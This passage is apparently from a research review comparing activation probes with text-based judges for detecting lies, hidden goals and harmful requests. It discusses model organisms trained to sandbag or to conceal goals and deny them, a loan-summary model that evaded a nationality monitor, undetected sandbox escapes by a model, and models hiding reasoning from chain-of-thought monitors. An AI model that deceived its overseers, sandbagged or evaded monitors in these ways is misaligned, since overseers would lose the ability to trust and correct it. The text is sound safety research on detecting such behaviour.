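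Most of what these probes detected was therefore visible in the text. The low scores are weaker evidence that the hidden states contain nothing else, because fine-tuning may change how a model represents a behaviour so that a linear probe no longer detects it. Alternatively, training a model to answer wrongly may simply teach it to give wrong answers, with no internal sign that it could do better, in which case the probe has nothing to detect and 0.51 is the right score.

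### Why the labels are hard to trust

Smith and colleagues give an example of how easily a false statement can be mislabeled as a lie. They told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. When Gemini then tells a user that it is Qwen, the statement is false and little else in the conversation shows which model is speaking, so it would be an ideal test for a probe if it were a lie. But Gemini rarely dropped the claim, even under questioning. This persistence disappeared when the instruction was to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction changed what the model believed, in which case Gemini was sincere.

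They also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. The model may have been hiding its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries of some applications. A deception detector should flag the model only if it was hiding its reasons, but the summaries could be the same in both cases.

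One option is to take the labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But every lie without such a statement then counts as honest. Suppose a model gives 100 honest answers and tells 100 lies, and states its intention to deceive in 60 of the lies. The labels would mark 60 answers as lies and 140 as honest. A detector that responds only to these statements would have an AUROC of 1.0, while a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.86, because 40 of its correct detections would count as false alarms.

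### Organisms with a checked belief

Cooney and colleagues based their doubts about existing model organisms on a survey of seven published families. The team behind one family had written that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Cooney and colleagues therefore made their own, training each of seven hidden behaviours into each of two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

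| Organism | What it does and denies doing |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering |
| Contextual optimism | Praises work uncritically if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic |
| Hallucinated citations | Invents references when answering questions about AI safety |
| Self-promotion | Calls itself PRISM-4 and favours itself when comparing assistants |
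| Gender secret (female) | Assumes that the user is a woman |
| Gender secret (male) | Assumes that the user is a man |
| Maths sandbagger | Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages |

To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it if asked. The base model answered about 2,000 generated questions under this prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small edits to the transcripts for consistency. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the transcripts, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

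They checked the organisms' beliefs mainly by reading the chain of thought, and kept a denial only if the reasoning before it clearly showed the hidden belief. For example, when a user asked one organism whether it believed the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it. It then wrote that it had no information about the user's gender.

Since training had taught the organisms to write such reasoning, the words might not reflect a belief that guides their behaviour. Cooney and colleagues tested three of the seven types on new tasks. One task was to translate into French a sentence in which the speaker says they were pleased with a trip. The adjective has to agree with the speaker's gender, and the organism used the feminine form. On tasks like this, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen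 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems. This is good evidence of the belief in those three types, but for the other four the only evidence is the chain of thought.

Each organism then answered questions about its own secret and control questions about things it does not do. A gender organism, for example, might be asked whether it knew the user's age. The table compares the median results with those for the prompted lies about trivia.

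| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Much of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds, which were set to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary requests and did not separate the organisms' lies from their honest answers. At its preset threshold, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance. But the probe kept about 60% of its margin over chance in AUROC, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not.

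The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt of a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe's AUROC was only 0.68 on these prompted denials, and the unrelated questions did about as badly, so both methods struggle with this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later losses.

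The judge that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors. Its score was high partly because the test included a denial as a lie only if the reasoning revealed the secret, and the judge could read that reasoning. The result shows that GPT-5.5 Pro can usually recognise a lie when the model has written down the truth just before telling it, but the test doesn't measure how the judge would do on a lie that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

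The model's reasoning was in its context when it wrote its denial, so the hidden states could reflect that textual evidence, yet the Apollo probe still did poorly. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot justify a claim such as "we are 95% confident that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". They think it more plausible that detectors will help as one of several auditing tools.

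### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to removing the text as a source of evidence. They used the seven organisms based on Qwen 3.6 and trained an eighth to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out GPUs. This model does so only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, and it denies having the goal.

In their test, this organism and a second model gave the same denial, but only the organism was lying. A judge that sees only the transcript has to guess which denial is the lie. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the true denials. This is the best evidence here that hidden states can reveal a lie that the transcript does not.

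The judge would be at less of a disadvantage if it could start new conversations. The organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to questions about GPUs from enterprise customers, so an auditor who asked a few such questions would soon notice. FAR.AI illustrates its argument with a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny doing so. The denial again shows no sign of the lie, but a few physics answers would expose it. Internal access is more valuable when a secret goal affects behaviour only in situations that an auditor is unlikely to think of.

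Bird Labs was also the easiest of the eight organisms for the probe. For the wider test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked every organism about its own goal, where a denial was a lie, and about other organisms' goals, where a denial was true. They removed the reasoning and, as in their agent tests, scored the probe by adding a follow-up question and comparing supplied answers. The question in this test was "Did you respond truthfully?" The probe had learned from 163,016 transcripts in which the text shows whether the model's statement is false, and none of its training labels concerned these organisms' goals.

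They also computed a baseline from the organism's own output probabilities after the same question:

self-report = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

The table shows AUROCs for both methods.

| Organism | Probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Hallucinated citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 |
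| Gender secret (male) | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Gender secret (female) | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.908 | 0.913 |

The model's own yes/no probabilities (self-report) did about as well as the probe, with a mean of 0.90 against the probe's 0.87. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and self-report caught 39%. Detecting these lies therefore required access to the model that told them, but mostly not to its hidden states. Villuri and colleagues found something similar on their logic task, where the logit margin captured most of what a probe could find.

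Combining the probe with self-report might work better than using either alone, because they have different strengths. At the strict threshold, the probe caught 42% of the lies on contextual optimism, while self-report caught only 7%. Self-report did much better than the probe on the gender organisms.

Self-report may also work less well on other models. All eight organisms are versions of Qwen 3.6 27B, and EleutherAI found that asking a suspect model to judge its own transcript worked for a Qwen model of the same size but not for Gemma or Nemotron. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four of the hidden behaviours in the earlier table. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A developer could also train a model to affirm its honesty whenever someone asks, which might defeat self-report but not the probe. Cooney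 and colleagues did not train their organisms to evade detectors, so their results don't test this possibility.

### What else could raise the score

Unlike the matched pair of denials, the wider test compares an organism's lies about one subject with its true denials about others, so a probe that scores some subjects higher could seem to detect lies. A control with the Bird Labs organism suggests this may happen to some extent. When the system prompt marks the user as a free customer, the organism no longer promotes the company, and Hollinsworth and colleagues treat its denial as sincere. The probe still ranked denials of the Bird Labs goal above denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75, when a probe that detected only lies should have scored about 0.5.

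The subject may explain this, or some trace of the goal may remain in the model. Either way, the effect was too small to cause many false alarms. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers. An audit that questioned the model only as a free customer would have missed the goal.

The probe did worst on the maths sandbagger, with an AUROC of 0.63 and only 5% of its lies caught. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the organism may not believe that it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it with no prior context. They point out that it writes "I am trained to" underperform in its reasoning, while the gender organisms write that they *know* the user's gender. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states without seeing the text. It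 also did worst on this organism.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried asking the organism a maths question first and keeping its answer in the conversation. With this example of its own underperformance in the context, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the probe works once the model believes it has the goal.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. With the example added, the conversation contains a wrong answer followed by a denial of underperforming, so a reader who can do the maths has evidence too. The falsehood was introspective before, but it is now at least partly contextual, which is the kind the probe was trained on. There was also some signal without the example, since the oracle scored 0.80 and self-report 0.72. And if a detector's failure is a reason to doubt the label, it is hard to say what result would count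 against the detector.

### Changed answers and political questions

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two more tests in which they consider the transcript insufficient to detect deception. In one, they took exam questions that a model had answered with the same letter ten times out of ten, then asked them again with a hint that pushed it towards another letter. They counted an answer as deceptive if it abandoned the original letter, and left out responses that mentioned the answer key. The follow-up question was "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

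From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the probe and self-report both came close to a perfect AUROC. The probe did better than self-report on Qwen3.5-2B and on the two smaller Nemotron models. But the text also contains clues, since a reader who can see the hint only has to check whether the answer follows it, and one who knows the subject can see that the answer is wrong. The test shows that the probe can recognise an answer the model would not otherwise have given, but not that a good judge would miss it.

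The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how false each answer was from 0 to 100. Answers above 90 counted as deceptive and those below 10 as honest. With the follow-up question, all four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3, so on some models the hidden states added information beyond the output probabilities.

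The probes cannot have added much to a well-informed reading of the text, because the labels came from a model that read the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues have in mind an auditor who can use only models with the same censorship. A probe would help that auditor because independent judges are scarce, but the answers would still contain the falsehoods.

The selection of answers also makes the test easier. Between 81% and 92% of each model's answers fell in the middle of the scale and were excluded, leaving only the clearest cases. Each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so detecting the topic could have improved a probe's score.

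### Why the two studies differ

Cooney and colleagues report that probes mostly fail to detect hidden goals, while Hollinsworth and colleagues, using largely the same model organisms, report that they mostly succeed. Part of the difference comes from how the studies measure performance. The balanced accuracies near 0.5 in the Cooney study depend on thresholds set on ordinary conversation. The Hollinsworth study emphasises AUROC and sets its strict threshold using each organism's own honest answers. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have answers already known to be honest.

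A gap remains when both studies use AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their most elaborate probe on the seven shared types of organism, with honest answers to control questions as the negative cases. Its median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Probe design explains at least part of the gap. The Did-You-Lie probe uses one layer and one token, while the newer probe combines six layers and every token of the last exchange. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. The newer design therefore accounts for about half of the gap if the simple probe uses the best layer, and all of it if the simple probe uses the worst.

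A complicated probe isn't always necessary, though. When the reasoning was removed and a follow-up question was added, an average of six simple linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the complicated probe. Using several layers may matter more than using a more powerful classifier.

The training data also differed greatly. The Did-You-Lie probe learned from lies about which country a city is in. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 28 families of examples, including games, role-play and false reports about tool use. Training on more varied lies ought to help a probe learn what lies have in common. This comparison can't show whether it did, because the probes also used different questions and tokens. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied dataset, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

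The 0.94 also comes from transcripts that still contained the reasoning, and the hidden goal behind these lies appears in that reasoning. The figure can therefore fairly be compared with Cooney and colleagues' results, but it is a poor measure of how well the probe detects a lie without textual evidence. The median of 0.91 with the reasoning removed is more relevant to that question.

Even that figure covers only a selected kind of lie. Both studies kept a denial as a lie only if the model had written about its secret beforehand. Hollinsworth and colleagues also dropped true denials if a monitor found signs of a hidden goal in the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning afterwards hides it from the detector but doesn't change which lies were selected. Smith and colleagues describe this labelling problem, and neither study shows how well a probe would detect a lie if the model had never written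 about its secret.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Such lies may become more common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

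One of these properties is the need to write down intermediate steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do on instruction, but they don't measure how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

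In another test, the Institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

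OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

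Judges that depend on the chain of thought would then miss more lies, which strengthens the case for probes. But researchers would also find it harder to test the probes, because both studies of hidden goals used the chain of thought to decide which denials were lies. If a model never wrote that it was lying, researchers would have to infer what it believed from its training or from its behaviour on other tasks, as Cooney and colleagues did with the French translations.

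## Do probes for harmful content add anything to a text classifier?

Harmful content is usually visible in the text, so a good enough reader can find it, whereas a lie may leave no trace in the transcript. A request for help building a weapon, for example, is dangerous regardless of the model's internal state. A probe for harmful content is therefore unlikely to detect anything that every text classifier would miss. It could still be more accurate than the classifiers in use, take less compute, or flag harm earlier.

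### Probes against word counters

In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, and mostly above 95%. A word-count classifier also does well on the datasets in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98.

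To find out what the probes were detecting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The correct label was now "harmless", but the probes gave it only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

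This experiment measures only false alarms. Wang and colleagues didn't reword the harmful prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether new wording would hide a harmful request from a probe. The probes also did very badly on harmful prompts from other datasets because of distribution shift, which affects most probes. Wang and colleagues didn't test the word counter on those prompts, and it might have failed too.

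When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use that understanding. That may be true, but they asked only about the original prompts, which a word counter also classifies well, and not about the bread version.

A fairer test puts alarming words in both harmful and harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. On prompts from another source, OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640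 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not.

These probes do more than match words, but the comparison favors them. The text classifier learned only from 450 prompts, while the probes used the hidden states of models pretrained on a large part of the internet. Any capable language model can tell a Python process from a person. The gap shows the benefit of pretraining, which a judge model would also have.

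More varied training data may make probes less dependent on one dataset's phrasing. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on a range of safety datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of training. On HarmBench, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.81, or 0.91 when the prompt was followed by a short instruction to classify the input. They do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

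### Probes against language-model monitors

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a harder task and against stronger competitors. The task was to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not the user meant any harm. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. They compared the probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some prompted and some fine-tuned on the same GPT-4o conversations.

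The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as the monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best monitor detected 55%. But the probe used about a millionth of the compute, if Llama was already processing the conversation for the user.

Llama 3.3 70B itself was one of the strongest monitors, so asking the model about a conversation worked better than training a probe on its hidden states. The probe outperformed the prompted model after McKenzie and colleagues added labelled examples from the test settings, and as few as 32 examples helped noticeably. They did not fine-tune the text monitors on the same examples, which might have improved them as much.

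A word-count classifier did clearly worse than the probe here, partly because the researchers had removed training conversations in which single words gave away the label. A single word could still mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o had labelled the test conversations by reading them, so all the high-stakes ones could be identified from the text alone.

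Google DeepMind got similar results with probes for Gemini, a commercial product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main measure is a weighted error rate that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table compares the probe they selected with three Gemini models prompted to detect the same requests.

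| Classifier | Weighted error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed newly generated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |

The probe ranks between the larger and smaller Gemini models and costs over 10,000 times less to run. The paper states that a variant of this probe outperforms all the language models, but the same results give the variant an error of 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's and Pro's. The error bars are wide, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues only prompted the text monitors. They tried eight other prompts without much improvement, but did not fine-tune a text classifier on the probe's training data.

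That difference in training matters even more for the largest reported advantage of a probe. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They divided agents' work sessions into short passages and labelled each as harmful or harmless. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and a monitor based on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

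The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 judged each passage in a single call, using a written policy. Adding data was still improving the probe's accuracy when the data ran out, so a text classifier with the same training might well have matched it. The labels came from a language model that read each passage and answered a series of questions about it. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat a single call to a monitor without beating that slower labelling process.

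The probe's lead also didn't extend to isolated cybersecurity questions, where all three text monitors did better at false alarm rates below 10%. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and the text monitors flagged at most 0.09%, although the monitors judged each session as a whole and the probe scored every token.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with two fine-tuned text classifiers, all trained to detect dangerous help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other is a fine-tuned model about a third of its size. The probe uses all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary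 conversations.

The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the Haiku one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores did, so the probe seems to make different errors.

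Adding the probe improves on a strong text baseline. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each combination on the test set, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally did nearly as well.

The gain may come from Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku 4.5, interpreting some exchanges better, rather than from information missing from the text. The probe was even trained on scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. Combining that classifier with the Haiku one would show whether a second strong text classifier brings the same gain, but the published comparison doesn't include this combination.

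Results from McKenzie and colleagues favour this explanation. Adding their probe improved several text monitors, including some that were weaker than the probe. It did not improve on the best performance of the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose hidden states the probe read, so the probe added little to what prompting that model already revealed.

### The argument from cost

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's total excludes the operations needed to compute the hidden states.

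A company can therefore run the probe on everything and send only suspicious cases to a text classifier. If the probe costs c_p per conversation, the text classifier costs c_t, and the probe passes on a share f, the average cost is

c_p + f · c_t

In Anthropic's production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a text classifier. If those cases are of ordinary length, text classification should take about an eighteenth of the compute needed to classify all traffic. Anthropic reports that the whole system uses about 40 times less compute than its earlier text classifier and 8 times less than a two-stage system without a probe. A faster text classifier accounts for a factor of about 3 in the 40-fold saving, so the probe accounts for only part of it.

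The system with the probe, which uses less compute, also refused only 0.05% of traffic, and testers found one serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours of trying to break it. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the earlier two-stage system without a probe. At the earlier system's rate, the same number of attempts would have found fewer than two serious vulnerabilities, so the test shows that security held up but not that it improved.

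Google DeepMind combined a probe with a Gemini model, sending a prompt to the model only when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. With Gemini Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were again wide.

Probes save less in practice than the count of operations suggests. Alfano and colleagues measured how much their probe slowed a running service with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but added the cost of that processor.

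Using a low-compute probe as the first stage also limits what the text classifier can catch. If the probe scores 5% of harmful conversations too low to pass on, the classifier never processes them. Companies therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms. The probe also has to suit each new model, which could mean retraining it at every release. Tsatsos found that retraining may not always be necessary. Probes trained on a base model worked about as well on two later models derived from it, with changes in AUROC between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest.

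A probe that made exactly the same errors as a text classifier would still be worth using because it takes so much less compute. Its success in production is therefore not evidence that hidden states contain knowledge missing from the text. The compute saving also depends on who runs the model. An outside auditor with a finished transcript would have to run the whole model to get its hidden states, which could easily take more compute than having a smaller judge model read the text.

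### Predicting whether the model will refuse

A probe is more likely to add information when it has to predict what the model will do next. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final answer would refuse or give harmful help. Each benchmark's own automatic grader supplied the labels. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers by a standard method.

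The text readers had the request and the full reasoning. They included prompted GPT models, classifiers built to recognise harmful text, and ModernBERT, a text model that Chan and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. The table gives F1 scores for s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a scale of 0 to 100 with refusals as the positive class. Random guessing scored between 24 and 33.

| Benchmark | Probe | Best text reader | Fine-tuned ModernBERT |
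|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 43.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 31.9 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The probe beat the text-based methods, including a trained text classifier, by 9 to 19 points. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not.

The probe's advantage is less clear on other models. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe still had the best F1 score, but a text classifier had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (53.2 against 52.7 on one model and 61.1 against 54.2 on the other).

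Chan and colleagues attribute the probe's lead to unfaithful reasoning, meaning that the model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reaches its decision. In one example, the model writes that a request is illegal and concludes that it should not help, but then helps. A reader who trusts this reasoning would wrongly predict a refusal.

That explains the example well, but the comparison doesn't show that the text lacks the signal. The harmfulness classifiers were used to detect harmful reasoning, which is a different task from predicting a refusal. ModernBERT was used for the right task, but it is a small model and its scores varied widely between runs. A stronger check would be to train a probe on another language model's hidden states as that model reads the same reasoning. If that probe did as well as the original, the signal would be in the text. Obeso and colleagues lost little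 accuracy when they swapped models this way to detect invented facts.

The probe may also have been predicting the first word of the answer, as Kazei's refusal probe seemed to do. Chan and colleagues did not test the model's output probabilities, so the hidden states may have added little beyond those probabilities.

A probe could also let a developer stop some harmful answers before the model starts writing them. For two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 by the end of it. The starting score suggests that the request alone reveals a good deal about whether the model will refuse.

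*AERIC* (2026) uses hidden states in a similar way, to stop a dialogue before harmful content appears on screen. But text classifiers can also work on unfinished output. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a separate monitor that reads a response as the model writes it and can stop it midway, and Anthropic's text classifiers check responses in progress. Chan and colleagues tested early prediction only with probes, so a text classifier trained on the same partial reasoning might have given the warning just as early.

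## Which baselines should an evaluation report?

A probe can beat one text-only baseline and lose to another on the same answers, so the choice of baselines largely decides what an evaluation seems to show. The problems in the comparisons so far suggest a procedure:

1. Choose labels that do not depend on wording, because a detector of length or style will otherwise agree with the labels' mistakes.
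2. Split the data by question or scenario, so that no detector can recognise a test question from training.
3. Score every level of access, from the question alone to the tested model's hidden states, since each rules out a different simple explanation.
4. Give the text-only detectors the same labelled data and tuning effort as the probe. Otherwise the comparison partly measures effort.
5. Train a joint detector on text and hidden states and report its gain over text alone, because two detectors with equal scores may catch different errors.
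6. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes difficulty as an explanation.
7. Repeat the test on a different kind of data and with revealing text removed, because probes often lose most of their lead in one of these tests.
8. Report how many cases the detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, since users act on a threshold.

### Labels and splits

Grading by the final answer avoids the bias of word overlap, but it can still count unfinished answers as errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* graded school maths problems by the final number. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of the answers counted as right. When the limit was raised to 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the grader could read were right. Many of the answers originally marked wrong were unfinished, which a reader can spot immediately.

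The same test had another leak. To hide the solution from the probe, Kirin cut some texts at the first appearance of the correct number, so where a text ended depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

Random splits cause a similar problem. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random. Rows from the same item therefore ended up in both the training and test data, which inflated the results.

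Leakage can also inflate a text-only baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the catalogue numbers of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the catalogue numbers had an AUROC of 0.983. No prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same invented number could, so the classifier may have memorised some of the invented numbers.

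### What each baseline rules out

| Detector | What a tie with the probe would suggest |
|---|---|
| Question only | The probe may be detecting hard questions |
| Answer only | The wording of the answers may give the label away |
| Surface features | A short script that measures length or format may be enough |
| Trained text classifier | Labelled examples of the text are enough |
| Judge model | General knowledge and careful reading are enough |
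| Output probabilities | The signal already reaches the model's output |
| Another model's hidden states | Any capable model that reads the text computes the signal |

A results table should end with the probe on the tested model's own hidden states. Each row should also list the text the detector received, because hidden states can reflect a system prompt that the judge didn't receive.

The question-only baseline is easy to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. Villuri and colleagues also tried to predict errors on their logic task before the model had answered. On data unlike the training data, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted errors better than every probe.

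When two models mostly fail on the same questions, a tie between probes on their hidden states is weaker evidence, so an evaluation should also report scores on the questions where the models disagree.

### Equal effort for probes and baselines

Researchers often try many versions of a probe and only one version of the baseline. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the version of a probe matters for lie detection. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B by Apollo's method, each with a pair of system prompts, one honest and one deceptive. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the tokens used. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

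The default prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets. The pair that did best on separate validation examples reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each test set after seeing the scores raised the mean to 0.797, but a user with unlabelled data could not do this.

Some of the gain from picking the best probe after seeing the test scores is luck. If 16 equally good probes have independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will on average score about 0.035 above the mean. But the differences between prompts are partly real. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on half of a test set, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

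Natarajan and colleagues' main comparison is between probes and doesn't include a text-only baseline. It would be unfair to compare the best of these probes with a judge given a single untested prompt. EleutherAI raised a small judge's mean AUROC by 0.168 just by changing how it used the judge, which is more than the 0.108 that Natarajan and colleagues gained by picking probes afterwards.

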